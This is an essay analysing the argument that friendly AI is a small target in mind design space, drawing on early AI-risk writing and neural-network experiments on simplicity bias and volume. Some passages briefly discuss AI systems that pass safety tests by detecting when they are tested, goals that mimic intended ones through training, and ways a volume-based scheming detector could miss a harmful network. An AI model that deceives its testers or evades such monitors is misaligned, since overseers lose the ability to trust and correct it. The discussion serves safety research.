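In his essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky listed four ways people might build an AI that wipes out humanity. They might go "probing around in AI design space" until they found a few things that worked, then combine these into a system that improves itself, without necessarily understanding why the parts work. They might use directed evolution or another partly random method that keeps no fixed goal. They might have a theory good enough to keep the goal fixed each time the AI rewrites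 itself, but not understand it well enough to pick a goal that does what they think it does. They might rely on brute force, since faster computers let "blind probers" succeed with less technical brilliance.

None of these searches picks a mind at random from the space of possible minds. People who search blindly discard whatever doesn't work, which is nearly everything they try. The theorists with the fixed goal search very carefully, but they fail because they are mistaken about what they have found.

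This list ends with Yudkowsky's remark that more computing power helps the probers but not the builders of Friendly AI. Taken as a forecast, it means that a longer search for things that work will find more capable AIs, but no larger share of them will be friendly. The search reading depends on this premise, which Yudkowsky stated in one short sentence in parentheses. The reading guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises a milder version from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which builders with more hardware are likely to need less understanding and to use more brute force.

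### Choosing a process into existence

In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) described optimization as a search in which a system hits "small targets in large search spaces". He pointed out that nobody could build even a decent wagon by sawing boards at random and nailing them together according to coin tosses.

He wanted people to make an AI as deliberately as they make wagons. He thought we would be much better off if we could "choose into existence" a powerful process aimed at a target we picked. He warned that if we don't steer, "we run the danger of ending up where we are going". The warning depends on AI development already having a direction, so it would make little sense if applied to a lottery.

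Yudkowsky compared careless development to natural selection, fearing that AI would come about through "a similar accretion of working algorithms". A process like this can be extremely good at finding what it selects for, but he warned readers not to invent reasons why it would also be friendly. Biologists before the 1960s had done that with natural selection, thinking up ways for it to produce the nice results they wanted, even though their wishes had no bearing on how selection works.

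### The lottery reply

The passage that sounds most like a description of a random draw is in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's September 2008 post about giving up his early plans. In late 2002 he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed him. When he tried to explain "the smallness of the target in the search space" to other would-be builders who were still making similar proposals, they would answer, "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?"

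These people had plans, so they were not choosing at random as in a lottery. Yudkowsky claimed to know that each plan, so far as it was coherent, would end in disaster. He complained that they could not see why their plans would fail and treated that ignorance as a reason to go ahead. He also mentioned having persuaded one of them that you can't just find the right fitness metric (the score that decides which programs survive) for an evolutionary algorithm. So he thought that even a search that tried to score programs for friendliness could fail to find a friendly one.

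Shane Legg argued in the comments that Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to build the first powerful AI, because it had set itself a harder problem than its rivals and allowed itself fewer methods. He preferred to make whichever AI came first as safe as possible, since a superintelligent machine that "only probably" killed us would be better than one that almost certainly did.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, replied that the target was too small for this to help. He compared it to a 150-bit key. Someone who has found the first 100 bits can't argue for finding ten more at the last minute, because those are useless without the other 40. With 100 bits known, a guess at the rest has about a 1 in 1.1 quadrillion chance of being right, and with 110 known, the chance is about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Yudkowsky liked the comment very much and thought it sounded like him.

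The analogy depends on the fact that a nearly correct key opens nothing and gives no sign of being close. If the lock clicked once for every correct bit, you could start anywhere, flip the bits one at a time, and have the whole key after at most 150 flips, even though the target would be just as small. Nesov expected no such help because human morality is an "unnatural category" that won't spontaneously appear in an AI's mind, much less become its goal. That is a reason not to count on luck, but it doesn't show that builders who test their systems will never get a sign that they are closer.

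### What a search for capability does to the odds

The search reading can be stated exactly. Let p be a baseline measure over minds, giving each mind the weight that describes how likely the builders are to try it. Let C be the set of capable minds and F the set of friendly ones. If the builders try minds according to p and keep the first capable one, then

P(the AI is friendly) = p(F and C) ÷ p(C),

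which is the friendly share of the capable minds. If friendliness and capability are independent under p, then p(F and C) = p(F) × p(C). The p(C) cancels, and the chance of a friendly AI is just p(F).

Suppose that p(C) = 2^−50, p(F) = 2^−30, and the two properties are independent. Finding a capable mind takes 50 bits of optimization power, and that mind has a 2^−30 chance of being friendly, or about one in 1.1 billion. If builders demand far more capability, so that p(C) falls to 2^−100, they have to search much harder, but the chance that the result is friendly stays the same. In the original example, finding a mind that is both capable and friendly takes 80 bits, because the 50 bits used to find a capable mind do nothing towards the other 30.

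Suppose instead that friendly minds make up a quarter of the capable ones. The chance of a friendly AI is then one in four, and the builders need only two more bits. Friendly minds can still be as rare in the whole space as before, because the minds that are both friendly and capable take up only 2^−52 of it. With these values of p(C) and p(F), the chance could be anything from zero to one, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

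The small-target argument can still hold if capability and friendliness are modestly linked, but not if they are strongly linked in our favour. If capable minds were a thousand times as likely to be friendly as minds in general, the chance in the example would still be only about one in a million. For the chance to reach one in four, they would have to be about 268 million times as likely.

The search reading does not need uniform sampling, because the derivation holds for any weights. The measure p could favour short programs, or programs that people find easy to write. The objection that nobody picks minds with equal probability therefore answers the random-draw reading but not the search reading.

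If all programs were equally likely, it would be harder to defend the claim that capability and friendliness are independent. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits are junk, and a program has to be a working mind before it can be either capable or friendly. Suppose that one program in 2^1000 is a mind, and that among minds, one in 2^10 is capable and one in 2^30 is friendly, independently of each other. Friendly programs then make up 2^−1030 of all programs but 2^−30 of the capable ones. Counting junk programs therefore makes friendliness look 1,000 bits harder to achieve than it is for someone who has already built a capable mind.

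### Why expect independence?

A mind could have two separate parts, an engine that makes plans and a slot that holds the goal. If capability depends only on the engine, friendliness depends only on the goal, and the builders choose each without regard to the other, then capability and friendliness are independent. This is true however the builders choose either part, because the probability of a combination is the probability of the engine times the probability of the goal. Some programs are close to this design. A chess program, for example, can usually play to lose as skilfully as it plays to win if someone reverses the sign of the score it maximises.

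Yudkowsky had doubts about separating an AI's capability from its motive. After warning in his chapter against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, he added that this separation was "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". Natural selection has no separate part where anyone could write in a different goal. For a system like that, we can't infer from the design that capabilities and goals are independent, so we have to find out which goals come with which capabilities.

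The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that intelligence and goals are statistically independent either, because it covers only which combinations of the two are possible. Almost any combination of human height and weight is possible too, but tall people are still heavier on average.

Yudkowsky himself hoped for one link between capability and friendliness. Replying to a commenter on his September 2008 post, he wrote that there is "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid", meaning stupid enough to charge ahead with an unfriendly AI. He hoped that nobody with enough intelligence and knowledge to succeed could stay careless for long, and called this the last thread on which our doom hangs. If he was right, capable AIs would come disproportionately from careful builders, so the skill needed to build them would also raise the chance that they were friendly.

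A later commenter thought this offered little comfort. The commenter wrote that oil executives seem very good at achieving their goals but also more willing than most to risk other people's lives, and that institutions can pressure decent people into serving institutional values. Yudkowsky's own remark about brute force adds another difficulty. If faster computers reduce the brilliance needed to build a powerful AI, less careful people can build one too, which weakens the link between ability and care.

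### Selecting for good behaviour

Builders usually want more than capability, and they reject systems they see behaving badly. This selection can make finding a friendly mind feasible even if friendly minds are rare, provided the builders can tell them from unfriendly ones. Suppose, as before, that only one capable mind in 2^30 is friendly, and that every friendly mind passes a certain test but only one unfriendly mind in a thousand does. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a mind is friendly by 1,000. If the builders have three such tests, and an unfriendly mind that passes one is no more likely to pass the others, a mind that passes all three has about a 48% chance of being friendly.

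However, the tests may all miss the same unfriendly minds. Suppose one unfriendly mind in a million would pass any test the builders could devise, perhaps because it can tell when it is being tested. Then no number of tests can raise the chance that a mind that passes is friendly above about one in 1,075. Whether a search can find a small target therefore depends much more on which errors the tests miss than on how many tests there are.

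Aiming at friendliness can also make one kind of bad outcome more likely. This was part of wedrifid's point about machines that torture simulated people, in the 2012 thread that MinibearRex opened. A blind search for capability would seldom produce a mind with any particular interest in people. The remark is clearly about a search, but it covers only this kind of machine. Builders who never tried to make an AI friendly can also produce one that turns everything into paperclips, so the remark doesn't support a general claim that dangerous minds arise from near misses.

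### Minds within reach

So far the builders have tried minds according to p. Real searches start from something that exists and change it step by step, which makes some minds much easier to find than others. If r(m) is how readily the search reaches a mind m, the chance of a friendly result becomes

P(the AI is friendly) = sum of p(m) × r(m) over F and C ÷ sum of p(m) × r(m) over C.

Suppose there are 1,000 capable minds with equal baseline weight, and only one is friendly. If the search is 999 times as likely to reach that one as each of the others, the chance of a friendly AI is one half. The search can also make a friendly AI less likely. If 250 of the 1,000 are friendly but the search is 1,000 times as likely to reach each unfriendly mind as each friendly one, the chance falls from one in four to one in 3,001.

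Multiplying each p(m) by r(m) and rescaling gives a new baseline, and using it restores the simpler formula. But friendliness and capability may no longer be independent under the new baseline, even if they were under the old one. A claim that they are independent therefore has to be about the minds that a particular kind of search would visit.

Participants in the 2012 thread saw how little anyone knew about that set. The commenter stcredzero, who had pointed out that researchers will produce only a limited number of AIs, added that those few might still be spread over a large region of design space. Another commenter, Maelin, noted that the minds people can make include human ones, since people have children. Maelin wondered whether the AIs people could soon invent would overlap much with the minds evolution can produce, but had no compelling argument either way.

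In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the essayist SE Gyges made reachability the main objection to the small-target argument. Gyges argued that people search from where they already are and can study the systems they have before building the next ones, so the useful questions are which paths lead to good minds and whether we know enough to choose one. Gyges found it hard to see how relatively small steps could go suddenly wrong unless researchers had vastly misjudged the size of a step or how well they understood their existing systems.

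Yudkowsky had begun his chapter with the same exception, writing that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Both writers could therefore accept a model in which people move through nearby designs. They disagree about how often those people will be badly mistaken and whether they will get the chance to recover.

### The comparison with creationism

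Gyges compared the small-target argument to a familiar creationist one. The creationist counts the possible states of a biological system, such as the amino acid sequences of a protein, and observes that almost none of them work. The creationist concludes that nothing could have found a working one by chance, any more than a tornado could assemble a Boeing 747. Creationists sometimes quote odds as low as one in 10^77 (about 256 bits) or one in 10^150 (about 498 bits).

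These numbers describe the chance of all the parts coming together at once. They don't account for natural selection or for how similar working parts usually are to one another. Gyges compared the creationist to someone who says that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Gyges also noted that the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Producing the green one from nothing would be extremely improbable, but evolution only had to modify a closely related protein.

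Gyges found the same mistake in a common use of the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two optimization algorithms do equally well when you average over all possible problems. This doesn't mean that optimization can't work, because the average gives most of its weight to problems with no pattern, in which you can't infer anything about one place from a good result in another. If AIs were like that, a thousand successful tests would be no evidence about the next one. Gyges added that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter later proved that the theorems fail under a measure that favours simple patterns.

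The comparison is fair to anyone who calculates p(F) and treats it as the chance of a friendly AI. One commenter under Yudkowsky's September 2008 post came close to doing this, writing that minds with even a marginal interest in us take up far less of the space of possible minds than minds that would readily wipe us out. Another commenter replied that most arrangements of a 747's components don't fly either, which is true but doesn't help much in planning a flight. The response was that a flight still has many points where a failure is fatal. That is a better argument for caution, because it concerns how a designed aeroplane goes wrong.

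The comparison is much less fair to the search reading. Creationists argue that selection for working proteins could not have found working proteins. On the search reading, Yudkowsky grants that a search for capable minds will find capable minds, and denies only that those minds will therefore be friendly. Similarly, biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and selection will never find a protein whose letters spell a chosen English sentence unless that protein helps the organism. The target may be no smaller than the target for a useful protein of the same length, but nothing guides selection towards it.

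Natural selection also produces traits it never selected for. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and no ancestor needed it to be red. Human sympathy for other species may be a similar by-product. If friendliness comes with capability in the same way, builders would get it without trying; otherwise, they would have to build it in. The comparison with creationism can't settle which is closer to the truth, because that depends on what other traits a search for capable minds produces.

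Gyges also thought the institute's writers were inconsistent. They accept that the space has structure when they argue that capable minds with very different goals will tend to seek power, but do not look for structure that might lead to good minds. That criticism has some force against a writer who infers doom from the size of the space. But a reason to expect power-seeking is not evidence that minds will also tend towards kindness. Gyges claimed only that incautious people could arrive at disaster, not that AI is inherently safe.

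### What the early writers meant

The early texts don't all support the same reading. The table includes one text from 2013 because Gyges relies on it heavily.

| Passage | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2004, on blind probers | Search | The probers keep what works |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, on accumulating algorithms and choosing a process | Search | He compares careless builders with natural selection |
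| The same chapter, on the map of minds | Ambiguous | He uses the map against reasoning from human minds and describes no way of picking one |
| Yudkowsky, June 2008, on a trillion bits | Ambiguous | He claims only that certain minds exist, but treats each mind as one "chance" |
| *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on the small target and the lottery | Ambiguous, closer to search | The image is a draw, but the people have plans |
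| Nesov's reply there, on the 150-bit key | Search | Builders find part of the key and can only guess the rest |
| Yudkowsky, December 2008, on antipredictions | Draw | He infers what aliens will lack from the volume of mind design space |
| Shmi, in the thread MinibearRex opened | Draw | A tiny share of programs becomes a low probability |
| Wedrifid, in the same thread | Search | Builders choose a mind or narrowly miss one |
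| Yudkowsky, 2013, as Gyges quotes him | Draw in its wording | He describes a superintelligence with random goals |

In the 2013 text, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with random goals, or "a randomly generated utility function", would do nothing we see as worthwhile with the galaxy, because it is unlikely to end up by chance with a preference for a diverse civilisation of sentient beings. Gyges called the passage "pretty conclusive" evidence that the argument assumes goals are drawn at random. The passage does describe a random draw, but only as a conditional, and someone can believe that random goals would be bad without believing that AI developers produce goals at random.

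Gyges's further claim that the counting intuition is the core of the institute's position and "always has been" is too strong. In 2004 Yudkowsky described four ways to build a disastrous AI, and none requires anyone to pick from the whole space. In the chapter he likened the careless route to natural selection, the process that creationists leave out. He had also answered the creationist comparison when audiences raised it.

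He did move easily between the two pictures, perhaps because the formula gives the same result for both if capability and friendliness are independent. In that case, a search for capability finds a friendly AI with probability p(F), just as a single draw from p would. Someone who already believed in independence could therefore use a lottery as shorthand for a search. Readers who didn't share that belief saw only the lottery, and they had good reason to object, because none of these passages contains a lengthy defense of independence.

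## Experiments on random and trained neural networks

Early writers had no general AI to examine, so they could only assume that capability and friendliness were independent or argue that they weren't. Neural networks allow a narrower test. Researchers can fill a network with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and see how it behaves. Training is a search, so they can also compare the networks it finds with randomly drawn networks that happen to fit the same data. The tasks are simple, such as telling one handwritten digit from another.

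### Random weights and simple rules

Choosing a network's weights uniformly at random doesn't make every behaviour equally likely, because many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this effect in a network that took seven on-off inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible rules for answering, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each and could express almost all of these rules.

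They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each rule appeared. Some rules appeared repeatedly, although the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be about one in 7 × 10^18 if all the rules were equally likely. They fitted a formula to the counts, and it implies that the most common rule would appear about once in 89 draws. They estimated that the probabilities of different rules span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest rules are.

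The common rules were all simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 answers. "Answer yes if the first input is on" is one such rule. Nearly all of the 2^128 rules are complicated, with answers that have no short description, so someone judging only by the number of rules would expect a random network to follow a complicated one. The bias towards simple rules helps only when the correct rule is also simple. When the researchers trained the network on examples of a complicated rule, it did badly on new cases.

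Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved one reason for the bias in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Suppose every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, and a small network with 100 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output follows some rule. A larger network with 1,000 hidden units can copy it by giving 5 units the small network's weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 995 to zero. The incoming weights of those 995 units then have no effect and can take any values, so the copy fixes only 1,500 of the larger network's 101,000 weights. If the weights are chosen uniformly at random, the larger network therefore follows the rule with a probability of at least 2^−6,000, whereas any one complete setting of the weights has a probability of 2^−404,000.

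Their theorem also covers learning. Draw random networks until one gives the right answer on N training examples, and let p̃ be the probability that a single random network follows the correct rule exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen network will be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new examples if

N > (−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) ÷ ε.

In the example above, about 42,000 training examples are enough to be 95% sure of at least 90% accuracy on new examples. A standard bound that counts every setting of the larger network's weights would require about 2.8 million. The proof assumes that some small network follows the correct rule, that the labels contain no mistakes, and that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

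Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed some of these restrictions by proving a similar result for deep networks whose weights can take any value in a range. An exact copy then has zero probability, so their proof requires the small network to keep working when its weights shift slightly. They also let an adversary change some of the training labels. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their guarantee stops improving at some point, however many examples are added, which matters for any method that relies on fallible human judgments.

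### Training compared with sampling

All these results concern networks drawn at random. Developers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a form of gradient descent that uses small random batches of data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether the two methods produce the same behaviours.

In their main experiment, a network with about 1.9 million weights learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from a standard collection called MNIST. They trained it a million times from different starting weights, stopping each time once it got every training image right, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. For comparison, they estimated how often a random network would give the same answers if it also got every training image right. For a set of answers f that agrees with the training set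 S, this is

P(f given S) = P(f) ÷ P(S),

where P(f) is the chance that a random network gives those answers and P(S) is the chance that it fits the training set.

There are 2^100 ways to label 100 images as even or odd, and only about one in 7.6 × 10^24 of them contains three mistakes or fewer, which makes a target of about 83 bits under a uniform measure. Yet the trained networks made 1.88 mistakes on average, so more than half must have made three or fewer. The estimate for random networks that fit the training data was slightly better, at 1.61 mistakes. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

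The result depends on both the training data and the uneven baseline. If every labelling of all 10,100 images were equally likely, fitting the first 10,000 would provide no information about the last 100, and the average number of mistakes on them would be 50. Without the training data, nothing would make a random network separate even digits from odd ones rather than, say, thick strokes from thin ones. The data rule out almost all labellings, and the bias towards simple rules favours those remaining that also work on new images.

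Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement when they used other training methods and other data, including clothing images, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. They concluded that the main source of the networks' success was present before training. Drawing random weights until a network fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they used a Gaussian process instead, a mathematical model that matches a random network exactly only when its layers are infinitely wide. Their evidence about which answers the two methods favour is therefore strong for very wide networks and weaker for the narrower ones people often use.

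### Guessing until the data fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, actually drew networks at random. Their "Guess & Check" method sets every weight at random, tests the network on the training images, and starts again if the network mislabels any of them. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of images, since coin tosses would label 32 images correctly only once in about 4.3 billion tries. They therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes. The network had more than 10,000 weights and was flexible enough to label every training image correctly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

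The guessed networks generalised about as well as the trained ones. To explain this, *Loss landscape is all you need* proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more volume than those that don't. According to the paper's slides, however, the comparison was between networks with similar loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the ideal ones, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Without this matching, the networks trained with SGD would do much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

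Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent tie between SGD and guessing to the starting weights used for SGD. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the same starting weights as Chiang's group, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. Those starting weights were so large that SGD nearly stopped improving once it had every training image right. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same because the overall size of the weights doesn't affect a guessed network's answers.

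They also ran SGD starting from networks found by guessing, and it improved almost all of them. So SGD was doing more than picking a typical network from those that fit the data. Widening the network helped SGD but not guessing, which they took as further evidence of a bias in SGD itself. Adding layers made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or made little difference, so they attributed that effect to the design of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied the effects of width and depth mathematically in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. In that model, guessing gets worse as width increases, and is provably inferior to gradient descent in that case, but it gets better as depth increases.

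The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 images, while a group led by Yang used far more and found that in many cases typical networks with a low training loss did as well as trained ones or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) covers the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Its smallest network had 75,958 weights, each either plus or minus one.

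Guessing would not have worked at that scale, so they used a counting method from physics. A program repeatedly flips a few weights, measures the network's accuracy on the training and test images, and steers away from pairs of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all the pairs about equally, the strength of the steering shows how many networks have each pair. For the networks that fit every training image, the researchers compared the most common test accuracy with the accuracy that SGD reached. SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, across three network designs and two sets of images.

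This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, though 600 images is still very few and practical networks don't restrict their weights to two values. It also makes the random-draw reading seem less implausible than it did as a claim about all possible minds. With enough data, training may resemble a random draw, but only from networks that fit the data, and with a heavy bias towards simple behaviour.

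### The volume around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the probability that the random procedure used to set a language model's starting weights would, without any training, produce a network that behaves almost identically to the trained model. The model studied was Pythia 31M, a small model with about 31 million weights.

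Scherlis and Belrose defined "almost identically" as an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of at most 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. KL divergence measures how far one language model's probabilities for the next piece of text are from another's. The "local volume" of the trained model is the total probability of the region around it in which every point can be reached in a straight line from the model without exceeding this limit.

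Nobody can map a region in 31 million dimensions, so they sampled it. They picked a random direction, moved away from the trained weights until the divergence reached the limit, and recorded the distance r. If every point counts equally, the volume of a region in n dimensions is

V = cₙ × average of rⁿ over all directions,

where cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For Pythia they used a version of this formula that weights each point by its probability under the starting procedure.

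The volume is hard to estimate because a few long directions contribute nearly all of it, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the longest ones. With a million weights, a direction only 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose used information that a common training method already records to sample more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, then corrected for having favoured them. This raised the estimates a great deal but probably still left them too low. A large overestimate is extremely unlikely, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most one in k.

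The experiments covered a network with 4,810 weights that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia. For Pythia, with divergence measured on 20 passages of text, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Because the method underestimates volume, the true number of bits is probably smaller.

The 1.2-billion-bit figure also depends on how much difference in behaviour one tolerates, as with the dials in the earlier example. By the trend in the results, raising the limit from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would lower the figure by roughly 100 million bits. The region also leaves out distant copies of the model, such as those with the same hidden units in a different order. The figure is larger than the length of Pythia's shortest description, since writing out its 31 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes only about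 1 billion bits.

Local volume counts only networks that behave like this particular one, so Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power would give a different and probably much smaller number of bits. Like the alternating strings, Pythia is rare but not hard to make. Random sampling has almost no chance of producing it, but gradient descent routinely produces language models of its size.

Comparing two volumes is more informative than looking at one. Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" version of the image classifier to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. By the end of training, its local volume was smaller than the normal version's, which they took as support for the idea that networks that generalise badly are more complex and occupy less volume. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume became the smaller of the two only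 at around 30,000 steps, when its results on new images also became clearly worse.

A difference in volume still doesn't determine which network training will find. For two regions of weights A and B, both with a low training loss, they wrote

log [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = log [volume of A ÷ volume of B] + log [density in A ÷ density in B].

P is the chance that training ends in a region, and density measures how much training favours an average point there compared with the starting procedure. Density therefore plays a similar role to reachability in a search. Under the strongest volume hypothesis, the density term is zero for networks with equal training loss. Scherlis and Belrose thought this was probably false for real networks. They preferred weaker versions, in which volume matters more than density, and said more research was needed to confirm or refute any of them.

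### From rules to goals

A bias towards simplicity could make friendly AI less likely, since it would probably favour simple goals over human ones. These experiments are evidence that neural networks have roughly this kind of bias, but they measured labels for images and reviews, or predictions of text, rather than goals. Nobody knows whether a goal that is simple to state in English is also simple for a network to represent.

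Training data can also override the bias towards simple rules. Suppose two rules fit every training example, one takes 20 fewer bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a rule's probability. The simpler rule is then about a million times as likely. If the developers add one example that the simpler rule gets wrong, and keep only networks that fit every example, they eliminate that rule. Adding examples on which the two rules agree leaves the odds unchanged. A developer who wants an AI with good goals therefore risks getting one with a simpler goal that leads to the same behaviour throughout training.

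Pakman and colleagues pointed out that "generalising well" has no meaning until somebody chooses what counts as a right answer on new cases. In these experiments the researchers already had the right answers for the test images, but developers have no such answers for what a very capable AI should do in situations people have never faced.

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that measuring volume might eventually help detect scheming and other unwanted hidden behaviour in a model. They could tell the poisoned classifier from the normal one using only training images on which the two behaved indistinguishably. This result is encouraging, but the poisoned network had learned to fail on certain images in addition to its normal task, which made it more complex. A network with a harmful goal simpler than the intended one might have a larger volume than a friendly network, so a test for unusually small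 volumes would miss it.

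## The objection that AI designs descend from human ones

Engineers build a new AI by changing a system that already works, and the result has to be useful enough that somebody keeps running it. Nobody builds one by choosing weights at random, though a random network is a useful baseline for an experiment. According to the descent objection, future AIs will therefore occupy a small, connected part of mind design space, because each design is a short step from an earlier one and people abandon designs that injure their users. Gyges had argued that builders can study each system before making the next. The descent objection includes the further claim that the systems will stay fairly similar to us, or at least tolerable to us. It would apply even to an AI that had never been trained on human writing.

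### Designs received from the past

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky's contribution to the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, reuses material from his earlier chapter on global risk. In a short commentary printed after it, Colin Allen accepted that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of design space, but he called the rest of Yudkowsky's story shallow. He wrote that both processes are bound by history because they modify inherited designs. Engineers start with a target and a choice of platforms from which to reach it, then repeatedly test and refine their work. Allen asked which platform a builder of Friendly AI should start from.

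This suggests an answer to a question that stcredzero asked the same year in MinibearRex's thread. Stcredzero pictured human minds as a subset of the minds that natural selection could produce, and those as a subset of all possible AIs, and asked about the AIs that a near-term civilisation could invent. On Allen's account, they would be close to the machines that civilisation already has, but they could still be very different from its people. A spreadsheet descends from ledgers and adding machines, and people made every version for their own use, but it has nothing like a human mind.

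Allen thought the risks would depend on the route to superhuman AI, so that one descended from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one descended from military robots. He didn't claim that descent makes AI safe. In the search formula, descent concentrates the baseline p around existing systems, but the share of nearby minds that are friendly could be high or low.

One reply to the objection is that systems can share parts and still have different goals, just as an ambulance and an armoured car can have the same engine but serve different purposes. This reply assumes that builders can change a system's goal and leave the rest alone, as with the chess program that plays to lose once someone reverses its score. If a system's goals are instead spread through its working parts, anyone who copies the parts also copies the goals, good or bad.

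Descent is also looser in engineering than in biology. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that AI developers share improvements across lineages, so one design can inherit from several. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, because they understand it well enough to predict some of the effects. A single redesign could therefore remove a good quality that every earlier version had.

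### Mind children

The image of AIs as our offspring owes much to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within forty years. In passages collected by organism.earth, he compared the simple machines of his day to newborns in need of parental care and foresaw a world in which the human race had lost its place to "its own artificial progeny".

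The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser reviewed the book in *No Loyalty to DNA* and took Moravec to be predicting a split in the tree of life more fundamental than the one between plants and animals. Moravec's image therefore never implied that the children would stay close to their parents or look after them.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, saw a growing resemblance between people and their tools. He compared industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates. He expected robots with the senses and movement of reptiles next, and later ones that learn like mammals. This "loose parallel" with evolution is about abilities, and a robot can move as well as a lizard without having a lizard's goals.

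### Hanson's argument from heritage

In their 2008 debate, Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI designs descend from human ones. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's forecasts contained "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". Yudkowsky's own argument was about what happens when someone opens the boxes and changes the designs, moving outside "the tiny human dot in mind design space".

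In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson replied that the agents in economic models are hardly human. They usually know everything, live forever and enforce every deal perfectly, so to a first approximation economists can't tell whether they are people or AIs. He also thought economists understood how thoroughly selfish agents can cooperate, perhaps with somewhat more spending on policing. His argument therefore didn't require AIs to have kind goals, as long as they kept trading under enforceable rules. One reader doubted that superintelligent beings with unknown motives would continue to respect human property.

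*Two Visions of Heritage*, a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, describes what Hanson expected future minds to inherit from us. He saw our heritage as a mass of innovations in cells, minds and economic habits. Most of it is "content" held within a slowly changing architecture, and it includes values as well as beliefs. People might first copy human brains into software, then make AIs by moving the content of those minds into new architectures. He expected values to keep changing, but he thought future minds would probably enforce limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would leave even unproductive "ancients" with enough to live on. That would be a success if the target is human survival, but not if it is the best possible future.

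Yudkowsky answered two days later with a list of his positions. He thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that a well-designed mind could learn from a small group of programmer-teachers and, later, a large pool of electronic data. If so, an AI could become powerful without inheriting most of what Hanson called content. Hanson objected that the clumsiness of evolution doesn't show how much of a mind is architecture and how much is content. He was right, but his own forecast depends both on content playing a large role and on the transfer carrying people's values along with their skills.

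In a later comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson (2012) presented AI risk as an extreme case of conflict between generations. He quoted a warning by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that machines might destroy what humans value, but replaced "machines" with "descendants". He thought their concern didn't depend on whether the descendants were machines or flesh. In his view, faster change makes each generation's values differ more from those of older people still alive.

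He extended this argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). Human cultures are very flexible and have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, and he expected technological and economic change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He argued that our human descendants would then soon be "unaligned" as well. In a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he called AIs "literally our descendants". He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour, and held that in humans most of these are now in culture rather than DNA.

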